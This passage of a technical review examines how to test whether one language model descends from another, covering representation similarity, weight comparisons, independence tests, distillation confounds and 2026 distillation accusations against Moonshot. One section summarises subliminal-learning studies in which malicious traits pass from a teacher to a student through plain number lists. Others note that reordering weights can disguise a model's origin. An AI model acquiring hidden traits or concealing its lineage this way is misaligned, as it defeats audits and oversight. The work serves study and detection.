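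In *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures*, Wolfram and Schein (2025) make a comparison closer to the one a tester makes. They ran 2,048 web texts through 24 language models from Google, Meta, Mistral, Microsoft and TII, and recorded the last token's activations at every layer. For one text, layer 10 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B shared seven of the ten nearest neighbours. Two random sets of ten texts would share about 0.05 on average. At layer 30 of the same Llama model, all ten neighbours were different from those at layer 10, and six of them were also among the ten nearest at layer 40 of Gemma.

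A layer can therefore resemble a layer of an unrelated model more than it resembles other layers of its own model. Wolfram and Schein found the same pattern in every pair they tested, with the best matches at roughly proportional depths. Some of the agreement is superficial, because many of the neighbours in the earlier layers were texts that ended by asking the reader to follow someone on Twitter, which the last token's representation could easily reflect.

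### Whether convergence survives better measurement

Gröger and colleagues repeated the comparison of language and vision models, using shuffled prompts to correct for chance and for the search over layers. Linear CKA had a correlation of 0.86 with the language models' ability before the correction and 0.45 after it. For nearest-neighbour overlap, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are close to each other, but that there is little evidence that their overall geometry converges. They call this the Aristotelian hypothesis.

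*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Nearest-neighbour overlap looks only at nearby inputs and ignores exact distances, while CKA looks at all inputs and depends on how far apart they are. To separate the two, the paper introduces a measure that covers all inputs but still ignores exact distances. It finds the shortest network of links connecting all the inputs in each model, then counts the links the two networks share. On the same 204 pairs of models, this overlap also remained after the correction and generally rose with model size.

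They then gave less weight to a shared link if the two models disagreed about its length. At a setting where a 10% disagreement cuts a link's weight by about 60%, the scores fell to 39% of their original value for neighbours and 35% for the whole network. At a setting ten times stricter, less than 6% of the original value remained, and the rise with model size flattened. This suggests that separately trained models agree about which inputs belong together, both among neighbours and across the network, but agree much less about the distances between them.

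*From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) finds that even the result for CKA depends on the method. For the first Llama models, corrected CKA against vision models rose steadily with model size when the researchers compared layers at a fixed depth, but not when they searched for the best pair of layers. The search repeatedly selected late layers, where the score expected by chance is higher and grows with model size. For Pythia, a family of open models from EleutherAI, debiased CKA rose with size under both ways of choosing layers.

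This dispute is about whether similarity increases as models improve, but a tester needs to know how similar unrelated models already are. The three 2026 papers also compare language models with vision models, whereas a test of origin compares two language models reading the same text, which have much more in common from the start. Still, if convergence is real, a threshold measured on 2023 models will be too low for 2026 models.

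A descendant starts with exactly the same distances between its representations of inputs as its base, while unrelated models seem to have mainly the same neighbours in common. A score based on matching distances could therefore separate descendants from unrelated models better than neighbour overlap does. This would need testing on known descendants, since further training changes distances too.

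### A pair that no threshold classifies correctly

In Tang's test, the base version of Qwen3-1.7b scored 0.674 against its own instruction-tuned version and 0.685 against the unrelated Qwen2.5-7b. A threshold of 0.67 would flag both models as related, 0.68 would flag only the unrelated one, and 0.69 would flag neither.

The two scores differ by only 0.011, so another sample of 200 questions might reverse their order. Even then, a usable threshold would have to fit into a tiny gap. With better measurements of the unrelated models, a tester can estimate how often a threshold will raise false alarms, but can't separate two groups that overlap.

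Different prompts might reduce the overlap. Wolfram and Schein compared Gemma-2-9B with its instruction-tuned version and found them similar at every depth on web text. On prompts written to test instruction following, the later layers were much less alike. Instruction tuning is also meant to change how models answer questions like TruthfulQA's, so those questions may understate how close a descendant is to its base. Ordinary web text would probably raise the scores of related models, but the tester would have to check that it doesn't raise the scores of unrelated models as much.

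### Choosing comparison models

To set a threshold, the tester scores the base against models that didn't inherit from it. These comparison models should resemble the suspect model in every way that could raise the score even without inheritance.

- **Size.** Ordinary CKA rises with width even when two models share some real similarity. Gröger and colleagues prove that if the true score is 0.25, for example, the measured score still approaches 1 as the models get wider and the number of prompts stays the same. Debiasing largely removes this effect, but larger models may also be more alike because they are more capable.
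- **Date.** Developers who collect web text in the same year get many of the same pages. Newer models are also generally better, which may make them more alike.
- **Language.** Suppose the base and the suspect both handle Korean well and the comparison models don't. On Korean prompts, the first two could look like relatives simply because they are the only ones that understand the text.
- **Tokeniser.** Two models with the same tokeniser split every prompt in the same places and end on the same token. A developer can reuse a published tokeniser and still train every weight from scratch, so independently trained models with the suspect's tokeniser are especially valuable.

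The comparison models should also have had the same kind of training as the suspect. If the suspect is a chat model for programmers, comparing it with base models trained mostly on news will make it look unusual for reasons unrelated to its origin. Other models from the base's developer are a good hard case to include. Qwen2.5-7b and Qwen2.5-14b, for example, scored 0.798, at the top of the range in Tang's test.

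Calling a comparison model "unrelated" is itself a claim about where it came from. If the model does descend from the base, its high score will raise the threshold, and the test may then miss other descendants. The safest choices are models whose developers have published the training data, code and intermediate checkpoints, as the Allen Institute for AI has done for OLMo-2.

### Setting the threshold

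The tester can then proceed as follows.

1. Fix the prompts, the token, the rule for choosing layers and the version of CKA before looking at any scores.
2. Score the base against each comparison model, and then against the suspect.
3. Score the base against several acknowledged descendants, including heavily retrained ones, to find out what a true relative scores.
4. Score the suspect against the comparison models too. If it scores as high with them as with the base, it is simply a model that resembles many others.
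5. Count how many comparison models score at least as high as the suspect. Add one, and divide by the number of comparison models plus one.
6. Repeat the test on several samples of prompts and report the spread.

The fraction in step 5 is a p-value. Gröger and colleagues use the same formula with shuffled prompts, but here unrelated models replace the shuffles. Nearly every pair of language models passes the shuffling test. Using unrelated models instead tests whether the suspect is more like the base than they are.

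Suppose the base scores between 0.58 and 0.79 against 19 comparison models, and the suspect scores 0.84. No comparison model reaches 0.84, so the fraction is 1/20, or 5%. If the suspect had no connection to the base and were otherwise a typical member of the group, it would score highest of the 20 models 5% of the time. If it had scored 0.77 and two comparison models had scored higher, the fraction would be 3/20, or 15%, which is weak evidence of a connection. A fixed threshold of 0.5 would have flagged the suspect and all 19 comparison models.

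With 19 comparison models, the fraction can't fall below 5%, however high the suspect scores. Reaching 1% takes at least 99 comparison models. If a tester finds only eight that match the suspect well, the lowest possible value is 1/9, or about 11%. Adding poorly matched models lowers this minimum without strengthening the evidence.

The threshold applies only to the prompts and settings that produced it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the general point that a representation depends on both the model and the input data, so the models alone are unlikely to explain how well two representations align. A tester who changes the prompts has to score all the comparison models again.

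### What a clean record guarantees

A method's developers often test it on unrelated pairs and report that it raised no false alarms. How much that guarantees depends on the number of pairs. If the true false-alarm rate is p, the chance of seeing none in n independent comparisons is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

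If a method raises no false alarms on n unrelated pairs, the 95% upper bound on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. Zeng and colleagues used 90 unrelated pairs, so a method that raises no false alarms on that many could still wrongly flag about one unrelated model in 30.

| Independent comparisons without a false alarm | Highest plausible false-alarm rate |
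|---|---|
| 20 | 14% |
| 90 | 3.3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

One false alarm among the 90 pairs would raise the limit to about 5%. The 3.3% limit holds even if the tester sets the threshold just above the highest of the 90 scores, which guarantees no false alarms on those pairs. It doesn't hold if the tester also used those pairs to choose the layer or the prompts. The tester then needs new pairs to measure how often the method gives false alarms.

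The rule also assumes that the comparisons are independent, but pairs that share a model are not. Tang's 84 unrelated pairs come from only 14 models, two versions each of seven base models. If one base model is unusual, 24 of the 84 pairs shift together. If each base model counts as a single observation, finding no false alarms rules out only false-alarm rates above 35%. The right limit lies between that and the 3.5% for 84 independent pairs. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) likewise gets 91 pairs from 14 models, so it is worth checking how many models are behind any large number of pairs.

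### Searching a registry

A tester who wants to find out where a model came from, but has no particular base in mind, might compare it with stored representations of 1,000 known models. Suppose the model descends from exactly one of them, and the test always detects a true parent but wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. The search will return the true parent and about ten false matches (1% of 999), so any one match has about a 9% chance of being the true parent.

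| False-alarm rate | Expected false matches among 1,000 models | Chance that a given match is right | Clean comparisons needed to confirm the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 9% | 300 |
| 0.1% | 1 | 50% | 3,000 |
| 0.01% | 0.1 | 91% | 30,000 |

The last column applies the rule of three. To make 30,000 comparisons without using any model twice, a tester would need 60,000 unrelated models, probably far more than developers have ever pretrained. So nobody can confirm that a score like this is accurate enough on its own to identify a parent in a large registry. Among Hugging Face's 2 million models, a 1% false-positive rate would produce about 20,000 false matches.

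Taking the highest score instead of every score above the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the Qwen3 example the highest score belonged to the wrong model. And if the true parent isn't in the registry, the search still returns about ten matches, all of them false.

A match from the same test supports a much firmer conclusion when other evidence already points to one base. Suppose the test detects 90% of descendants and wrongly flags 1% of unrelated models. A match then multiplies the odds of descent by 90. If a leaked document or a copied configuration file had already made descent as likely as not, the odds become 90 to 1, a probability of about 99%. If the match is instead for a model picked at random from 1,000, only one of which is related, the odds rise from 1 to 999 to 90 to 999, a probability of about 8%. The second calculation applies when an accuser found the match by searching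 through many models, even if the accusation names only one.

A match is also better at identifying a family than a single model. In Zhang's test, Llama 2's descendants had an average CKA of 0.997 with it at layer 18, so a registry that listed Llama 2 and fifty of its fine-tunes would probably match any new fine-tune to most of them. The registry should group its entries by common ancestor and report the group. An exact copy is easier to identify because its hidden states equal the original's, apart from rounding, so the tester can compare the numbers directly and doesn't need CKA or a threshold.

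Except for exact copies, representations are best used to narrow the search. A second test would cut the ten false matches to about 0.1 if it also had a 1% false-alarm rate and its errors were independent of the first test's. Another score computed from the same hidden states would probably repeat many of the same errors, so the second test should use different evidence, such as the weights.

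## Models trained on another model's outputs or on the same data

Two models can also resemble each other because one was trained on text the other generated, or because both were trained on the same web pages. Neither kind of training copies weights, so a tester who finds a similarity has to work out whether either could have caused it.

### What each relation should leave behind

In the usual kind of distillation, a student model learns to predict a teacher model's answer to a prompt, token by token. Training scores only the student's predictions of the text, not the hidden states that produce them. If the teacher stores a piece of information in entry 812 of its hidden state, the text doesn't show this, so training doesn't push the student to use the same entry. The student should pick up the teacher's phrasing, knowledge and mistakes, but keep the coordinates that its own weights started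 with.

Training a student on a teacher's inner activations, or hidden states, is an important exception. Frontier Model Forum's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes this from training on the teacher's inputs and outputs. The training program penalises the student when its hidden states differ from the teacher's. If it compares them entry by entry, the student can acquire the teacher's coordinates without inheriting any weights, and a classifier fitted to the teacher might work on the student unchanged. A tester could easily mistake such a student for a descendant of the teacher. But this training needs the teacher's hidden states, so it is possible with an open model or inside the teacher's own company, but not through an online service that returns only text.

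These are the traces to expect in each case:

| Relation to the other model | Weights | Coordinates | Geometry | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inherited its weights | Close at first | Shared, unless disguised | Usually very similar | Similar until further training changes them |
| Trained on its text | Unconnected | Not shared | Perhaps slightly more similar than for other models | Similar on the tasks taught |
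| Trained on its hidden states | Unconnected | Possibly shared | Very similar | Similar |
| Trained on the same data | Unconnected | Not shared | Somewhat similar | Somewhat similar |

### DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen is a useful test because its starting weights came from Qwen and its training text came from R1. As 林 (2026) explains in *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑*, the Chinese company DeepSeek used its reasoning model R1 to generate training data, then trained smaller models based on Qwen and Llama on that data. The licences reflect both sources, since DeepSeek lets others distil R1 and each distilled model also lists its base model's licence.

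*TokenPrint* measured which models the distilled ones resemble. It runs each model on 250 short prompts, such as "The capital of Burkina Faso is", and takes the last token's hidden state near the final layer. The model's own output layer converts this state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the 20 highest-scoring tokens are kept as text. The similarity of two models is the number of tokens in both sets divided by the number in either, averaged over the prompts. For example, two sets of 20 that share 13 tokens score 13/27, or 0.48. Reordering the entries of a model's hidden states wouldn't change its similarity scores, because the output layer would be reordered to match.

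The paper compared five distilled models with 33 candidates each:

| Distilled model | Most similar candidate | Actual base |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 1.5B | Qwen3-0.6B, 0.27 | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, 0.26 |
| Qwen, 7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.31 | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, 0.31 |
| Qwen, 14B | Distilled Qwen 32B, 0.47 | Qwen2.5-14B, 0.46 |
| Qwen, 32B | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, 0.58 | Qwen2.5-32B, 0.57 |
| Llama, 8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 0.32 | Llama-3.1-8B, 0.29 |

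The actual base always ranked first or second, and when it ranked second, a close relative ranked first. The 7B result is the most impressive, since a guess from size and tokeniser would have been the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B. But the search always ranks some candidate first, even if the true base isn't among them. When the researchers removed the base, its instruction-tuned version and the other distilled models from the candidates, the top two scores were within 1% of each other in four of the five cases. A narrow lead may therefore mean that the true base isn't on the list.

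R1's influence is much weaker. The distilled Llama and the distilled Qwen 14B had the same teacher but different bases, and they scored 0.24 against each other, compared with an average of 0.22 for models with no documented relationship.

R1 wasn't among the candidates, so the nearest substitute was DeepSeek-V3, which comes from the same base. The researchers sampled its answers through DeepSeek's online service and counted how often each of 13 local chat models would start with the same token. The distilled Llama matched DeepSeek-V3's first token on 79% of prompts and Llama-3.1-8B on 69%, so training on R1's text probably did make the distilled model more like DeepSeek. But Qwen2.5-7B matched on 83% and InternLM on 85%, so the test ranked both above the distilled Llama even though they were released before R1 existed.

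R1's weights are public, and CKA can compare models of different widths, so a tester with enough hardware could compare the student's hidden states directly with R1's. To interpret the score, the tester would also need to score the original Qwen base against R1 on the same prompts, because only the difference between the two scores could come from distillation.

### How much similarity comes from shared data

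Two models' top-20 lists may overlap just because both contain common words. *TokenPrint* estimates this overlap by comparing one model's list for a prompt with the other's list for a different prompt, then subtracts it from the raw score to get the excess similarity.

The key comparison uses EleutherAI's Pythia models, which come in several sizes. All of them were trained on the Pile, but none started from another's weights.

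| Relation | Pairs | Raw similarity | Excess similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same data, no shared weights | 3 | 0.48 | 0.35 |
| Distilled model and its base | 3 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Same family, mostly different sizes | 36 | 0.38 | 0.28 |
| Successive generations from one developer | 30 | 0.37 | 0.25 |
| No known connection | 418 | 0.22 | 0.17 |

This seems to show that shared data makes models more alike than shared weights do, but the second row contains only three pairs, all R1 distillations, with raw scores of 0.57, 0.31 and 0.29. Ordinary instruction tuning changes a model much less than R1 distillation does. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.81 against its instruction-tuned version and Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.76, whereas no pair of Pythia models scored above 0.51. A lightly tuned descendant is therefore easy to distinguish from a model that was only trained on the same text, but a heavily retrained one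 may not be.

The Pythia models also share a tokeniser and a training recipe, which could explain some of their similarity. The researchers therefore compared them with other models trained on the Pile, this time using the final outputs.

| Compared with Pythia | Main difference from Pythia | Excess similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Other Pythia models | Size | 0.43 |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | Separate project at EleutherAI | 0.43 |
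| RWKV-4-Pile | Not a transformer | 0.43 |
| Cerebras-GPT | Developer, tokeniser and recipe | 0.35 |
| Models with no documented relationship | – | 0.15 |

The similarity is therefore almost as high when the architecture differs. The evidence on tokenisers is less clear because the paper contradicts itself. It says in one place that RWKV and Pythia have different tokenisers, but its discussion treats 0.43 as the score for models that share one. The Cerebras result of 0.35 is safer evidence for what happens when the tokeniser changes too, and it is still more than twice the score for models with no documented relationship.

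The similarity also appears before the models have learned many facts. After 0.7% of training, two Pythia models already had an excess similarity of 0.25, but the right answer was among their top 20 tokens for only 2% of the factual prompts. The similarity probably came from simple patterns of which words follow which, since the models had learned too few facts for shared knowledge to explain it. The order of the training text made no measurable difference, with raw similarity scores of 0.463 for pairs trained on it in the same order and 0.462 for pairs that weren't.

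Shared training data can easily lead to a false accusation of copying. GPT-2 and OPT, which OpenAI and Meta trained separately on overlapping web text, had a raw similarity of 0.40, while the distilled Llama scored 0.29 against its actual base. A test with any threshold between these values would wrongly flag OPT as a copy of GPT-2 and miss the distilled Llama's real descent. *TokenPrint* also explains more generally that if inherited weights and shared data could lead to the same outputs, no score calculated from those outputs can tell which one caused them.

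CKA has a similar weakness. In Li and colleagues' experiment with small models, the unrelated model was trained on the same web pages as the base, and after code training it scored slightly higher than the true descendant. When testers know or suspect what data a model was trained on, they should include models trained independently on the same data in the comparison group.

### REEF and the model with three teachers

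Zhang and colleagues reported that REEF can identify a model's teachers as well as its base. They tested it on FuseLLM-7B, the Llama 2 descendant that also learned from the predictions of OpenLLaMA-2 and MPT-7B. Its similarity scores were 0.6713 with OpenLLaMA-2 and 0.62 with MPT-7B.

Those two scores need a control. FuseLLM is almost identical to Llama 2, so Llama 2 itself must score nearly the same against OpenLLaMA-2 and MPT, whether or not FuseLLM learned anything from them. CKA makes it possible to calculate how close those scores must be, because it is the cosine of an angle:

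1. A CKA of 0.9996 puts FuseLLM 1.6 degrees from Llama 2.
2. A CKA of 0.6713 puts FuseLLM 47.8 degrees from OpenLLaMA-2.
3. Llama 2 must then be between 46.2 and 49.4 degrees from OpenLLaMA-2.
4. The cosines of those angles are 0.69 and 0.65.

Llama 2 would therefore score between 0.65 and 0.69 against OpenLLaMA-2, if the team used the same prompts and layers throughout. The same calculation gives 0.60 to 0.64 for MPT. Training on OpenLLaMA-2's predictions could have raised FuseLLM's score by at most about 0.02, and may have lowered it.

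The researchers' other methods did not detect either teacher. Comparing weights directly gave scores of 0.9997 for Llama 2, 0.0194 for OpenLLaMA-2 and 0.0000 for MPT, and comparing outputs gave 0.9999, 0.0100 and 0.0000. A simpler explanation for REEF's high scores on the teachers is that it gives unrelated models high scores, as it did for all 84 unrelated pairs in Tang and colleagues' test. The paper instead presents the scores as a success for REEF where the other methods failed. The FuseLLM result is good evidence that REEF can identify an inherited base, but not that it can detect a teacher.

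### Traits that pass through unrelated text

Distillation can sometimes transfer more than the text seems to contain, and whether it does depends on the student's starting weights. Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) call this subliminal learning. They told GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained anything other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of GPT-4.1 nano on the rest. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards.

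Harmful traits passed from teacher to student in the same way. One teacher had become broadly malicious after training on insecure code. Students trained on numbers it generated gave malicious answers to nearly 10% of neutral questions, while the original model gave none.

Traits mostly failed to pass from teacher to student when the two had different base models. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which could each acquire the other's traits and which the researchers report share an initialisation. They found the same dependence in a small network that classifies handwritten digits. The student was trained on random noise to match only those teacher outputs that had nothing to do with digits. It still classified more than half of the test digits correctly, provided that it had started from the teacher's initial weights.

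A short calculation shows why the starting point matters. Suppose a teacher and student both start from the same weights, and the teacher then acquires a trait through a small change v to its weights. On any input, the teacher's output now differs from the student's by about Jv, where J is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes. A small training step that reduces the squared difference moves the student's weights in the direction JᵀJv. To see whether this is towards the teacher, take the inner product of the step with v:

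vᵀJᵀJv = |Jv|² ≥ 0

The result is never negative, so learning from the teacher's output on any input, even a list of numbers, moves the student towards the teacher's weights or leaves it where it is. The argument fails if the student started from different weights, because its J is different and v no longer describes the gap between the two models.

Later work found that the effect is fragile. Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, traced it to a small number of tokens that teachers with different traits would have written differently. Ignoring those tokens in training mostly stopped the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts usually stopped it too. *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* (2026) shows that hidden traits can also reach models with different architectures if someone selects the training examples for that purpose.

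These results suggest a way to test where a model came from. A tester could give the base model a harmless preference, have it write numbers, and fine-tune the suspect and several unrelated models on those numbers. If only the suspect picked up the preference, it probably shares a starting point with the base, as GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 do. Reordering the suspect's hidden entries shouldn't defeat the test, because training treats every entry the same way. A negative result would be only weak evidence against a shared origin, because the effect easily fails even between closely related models. The test would also first need trials on descendants with known histories.

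### The accusations against Moonshot

In 2026 several American accusers said that Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, had distilled American models. They alleged that it had collected text from these models, not that it had copied their weights.

In February, Anthropic, the developer of Claude, accused Moonshot, DeepSeek and MiniMax of "industrial-scale campaigns" of distillation, according to CyberScoop (2026). In July, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, said that Moonshot had covertly distilled American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, for its new Kimi K3. OpenAI made its own accusation on 30 September, as Ruberry (2026) reported in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*.

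Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides the most detailed evidence. It attributes to Moonshot more than 23 million exchanges with Claude between May and July. It says that over ten days Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its own customers' requests to Claude through 5,380 fraudulent accounts and presented the answers as Kimi's. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved at least some of these exchanges and extracted Claude's reasoning from them to train its models.

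This evidence comes from Anthropic's records of accounts and requests. They can show that someone collected a lot of text, and perhaps who it was. They are weaker evidence of what happened to the text afterwards, and outsiders can't inspect them. They also don't support the July accusation about Fable 5, because Anthropic's account of the Moonshot case names only its Opus models.

Moonshot has said little officially. 林 reports that the company declined to comment to Bloomberg on Anthropic's September findings, and that China's commerce ministry had already called American distillation charges against Chinese companies unfounded. Moonshot employee Randy Xian gave the sharpest reply, quoted in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026). He noted that Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that Moonshot must have trained a new frontier model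 in 15 days.

The joke is a good argument against the idea that Moonshot built K3 from Fable's outputs from the beginning. It doesn't rule out a short final round of training on them, or the use of earlier Claude models over a longer period.

Outside researchers complained in July that the White House had offered no evidence, and some argued that using a model's output isn't theft because nobody holds copyright in it. Others later studied Kimi's behaviour and found it consistent with distillation, but one of them, Joachim Schaeffer, said in The Stack's *Stolen valor* that "there's no proof". Anthropic accepts that distillation is legitimate in itself, and its head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company uses it on its own models. The dispute is therefore partly about permission and fraud, which can't be settled by measuring a model.

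Comparing representations couldn't show whether Moonshot trained on Claude's answers either. The first obstacle is that Anthropic and OpenAI keep their weights closed, so outsiders can't obtain the hidden states to compare. Anthropic could compare Claude with the Kimi models whose weights Moonshot has published, but nobody else could check the result.

Even with access, the main problem is that training on text from Claude should change Kimi's representations only slightly. If the 23 million exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens and Moonshot trained on all of them, that would be 46 billion tokens, less than a tenth of the further training that turned Llama 2 into Code Llama. Kimi's representations would still mostly reflect Moonshot's own pretraining. A low similarity score between Kimi and Claude therefore wouldn't rule out that Moonshot trained on Claude's outputs, and a high one might show only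 that both are capable models trained on much the same web data.

It would also be hard to find comparison models for setting a threshold. They would have to resemble Kimi but never have learned from Claude, but Anthropic says it has found distillation campaigns by seven Chinese developers since February, including Alibaba and DeepSeek. Public web pages now contain a lot of text written by Claude and other models, so even a developer that never distilled anything may have trained on some of it.

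Testers can compare answers without access to Claude's weights, but the results can mislead. *TokenPrint*'s test with DeepSeek-V3 showed that other models can agree with a supposed teacher more than its real student does. If Moonshot forwarded requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, a tester who used Kimi's online service might have been comparing Claude with itself. Downloading Kimi's published weights and running them locally avoids this second problem.

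Moonshot's records would be much better evidence. Its training data would show whether it used Claude's answers, and checkpoints saved before and after the relevant stage of training would show what that stage changed. An auditor could score both checkpoints against Claude on the same prompts, but would need cooperation from both Moonshot and Anthropic.

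## Checking the result against weights, layer-by-layer changes and initialisation

A high CKA score may come from shared training data, so it needs a second check that shared data alone can't explain. The best check is to compare the models' weights. Two models trained on the same text from different random initialisations end up with weights that don't match, while a descendant starts with its base's weights and moves away from them gradually. The tests below run roughly from the simplest to the most elaborate, and all except the last group need access to both models' internals.

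### Comparing the weights directly

The simplest test is PCS, the first score in HuRef, a method that Boyi Zeng and others published in 2024. PCS is the cosine similarity between two vectors, each containing all of one model's weights.

1. Pair up the two models' weight matrices by name and layer.
2. In the matrices that hold one row per token, keep only the tokens that both models have.
3. Write out the remaining numbers in the same order for each model and compute the cosine.

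Lightly tuned descendants of Llama 2 score above 0.99. Unrelated models averaged 0.034 in a test by Tang and colleagues.

Skipping step 2 can ruin the comparison. If a developer adds one token to the vocabulary, the token table gains a row. When the model is flattened into a single list, every number after that row shifts by the width of the model, so the cosine compares weights from different positions. This probably explains why Zhang and colleagues, who flattened each model this way, got a cosine of 0.025 for WizardMath. Tang and colleagues aligned the matrices first and got 0.9996 for the same pair.

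PCS can also be too high. The small unrelated models that Li and colleagues trained from different seeds scored 0.30 and 0.33. One likely reason is the normalisation weights, which usually start at 1 in every model. A 12-layer model of width 768 has about 19,200 of them, so their squares also add up to about 19,200. If the other 100 million weights are typically 0.02 in size, their squares add up to 40,000. Two such models would score 19,200/59,200, or 0.32, even if they were unrelated. Leaving out the normalisation weights avoids this.

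### Products that ignore reordering

A developer who reorders the hidden state's entries also reorders the weights, so PCS no longer shows that the models are related. HuRef's second score, ICS, is unaffected because it uses products of matrices in which the reordering cancels out.

For example, the attention part of a layer controls how much each token draws on the others. It multiplies one token's hidden state by a query matrix W_Q and another's by a key matrix W_K, then takes the inner product of the results. Let E be a table with one row for each of a few thousand chosen tokens, holding the numbers that the model assigns to that token before the first layer. The product is then

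E W_Qᵀ W_K Eᵀ

If P is the reordering, the disguised model has EP, W_Q P and W_K P in place of E, W_Q and W_K. The product becomes E P Pᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K P Pᵀ Eᵀ, which equals the original because PPᵀ is the identity matrix. HuRef builds similar products from other parts of the layer. ICS is the cosine similarity between the two models' products, usually for the last two layers.

According to the survey *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), HuRef then turns these products into a picture and backs it with a zero-knowledge proof. Such a proof lets an owner show that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it, which could help when a developer won't hand over its weights.

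### Why papers disagree about Code Llama

Weight scores fade as a descendant gets more training, but the published figures disagree about how fast. These are the scores against Llama 2 7B:

| Descendant | Score | Zhang and colleagues | Tang and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WizardMath (1.8 billion tokens) | PCS | 0.025 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 (13 billion) | PCS | 0.013 | 0.928 | – |
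| Code Llama (500 billion) | PCS | 0.011 | 0.533 | 0.686 |
| Llemma (700 billion) | PCS | 0.010 | 0.508 | – |
| WizardMath | ICS | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-Llama-2 | ICS | 0.500 | 0.463 | – |
| Code Llama | ICS | 0.255 | 0.018 | 0.337 |
| Llemma | ICS | 0.226 | 0.016 | – |

The shifted list would explain the first PCS column, where the scores drop sharply at WizardMath and then barely change. The other two columns are more believable, and suggest that about half of the original direction remains after 500 billion tokens of training, far more than unrelated models share.

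The ICS results are harder to explain. The teams agree on the lightly trained models, but their figures for Code Llama differ by a factor of almost 20. A fourth estimate, calculated from the Z-scores that Zeng and colleagues report for HuRef, is about 0.23. Tang's low figures may come from the choice of tokens, though nobody has tested this. Tang's team used 4,096 rare tokens, and some tokens that are rare in prose are common in code, so training on code could change them a lot.

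The choice of threshold matters as much as the disagreement. A threshold of 0.5 would miss Code Llama in all four tests. But the highest ICS among Zeng and colleagues' unrelated pairs was 0.12, and a threshold just above that would detect Code Llama in three of the four.

### Tests that return a p-value

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) directly tests whether two models began from separate random weights. The null hypothesis is that they did, even if both learned from the same data or one learned from the other's outputs. This is the hypothesis to test when a model is claimed to be "trained from scratch". Shuffling prompts to get p-values tests something much weaker.

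Each layer has a feed-forward block with thousands of units, each of which computes one intermediate number. The method relies on the fact that random initialisation is equally likely to put a unit in any position, so a unit in position 40 could just as easily have ended up in position 7,000. If two models were initialised separately, the unit in the second that most resembles unit 40 of the first could be in any position, but in a descendant of the first it should still be in position 40.

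1. Take the same feed-forward weight matrix from both models, with one row per unit.
2. Compute the cosine between every row of the first and every row of the second.
3. Find the one-to-one pairing of rows with the highest total cosine.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the paired positions, r = 1 − 6Σd²/(h(h² − 1)), where h is the number of units and d is the difference in position for each pair.
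5. Convert r into a p-value, the probability of a correlation at least this high if the pairing were random.
6. Repeat for every layer and combine the p-values.

Suppose a layer has five units, and the pairing matches units 1 to 5 of the first model with units 1, 2, 3, 5 and 4 of the second. Two positions are off by one, so Σd² is 2 and r is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. Of the 120 possible orders, 5 give an r of at least 0.9, so p is about 4%. The chance of ten units falling in perfect order at random is one in 3.6 million, and each layer of Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 units.

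Step 6 uses Fisher's method, which adds up the logarithms of the p-values and multiplies the sum by −2. Two layers with p-values of 0.05 and 0.10 give 10.6, which corresponds to a combined p-value of 0.03. This works because the orders of units in different layers are independent if the models are independent.

Zhu and colleagues ran the tests on all 210 pairs of 21 models with Llama 2's architecture and identified all 69 related pairs. Of these, 66 are pairs among the 12 models they count as belonging to Llama 2. The p-value against Llama 2 was below 2.2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest number the software could store at full precision, for Code Llama, Llemma and Vicuna 1.5, which all descend from Llama 2. It was 0.16 for Vicuna 1.1, which descends from the first Llama.

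*Independence Tests for Language Models* also checked whether shared training data could make the tests wrongly indicate a common origin, a control that CKA lacks. It compared two 7-billion-weight OLMo models trained on the same dataset from different random weights. Four tests at four points in training gave 16 p-values, from 0.027 to 0.93, about what chance would produce. The runs stopped at 18 billion tokens, but the p-values showed no trend up to that point.

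The p-values are exact if the training procedure for at least one of the two models treats all units alike, as standard procedures do. A developer who tests a competitor's model against its own can therefore rely on a low p-value without having to trust the competitor. A high p-value doesn't rule out a match, because the competitor could have hidden it by reordering the units.

### A version that tolerates reordering

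In most current models, each feed-forward unit computes two numbers, a gate and an "up" value, and multiplies them. Anyone who reorders the units has to move both. Zhu and colleagues' second test therefore pairs the two models' units twice, once by their gate values on a set of texts and once by their up values, and measures whether the pairings agree. Both pairings show the same reordering if one model is a reordered descendant of the other, but they should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

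There is no proof that this version's p-values are valid, but on the 141 unrelated pairs they were spread evenly between 0 and 1, as valid p-values would be. The p-values for all the related pairs were again at or below the smallest number the software could store.

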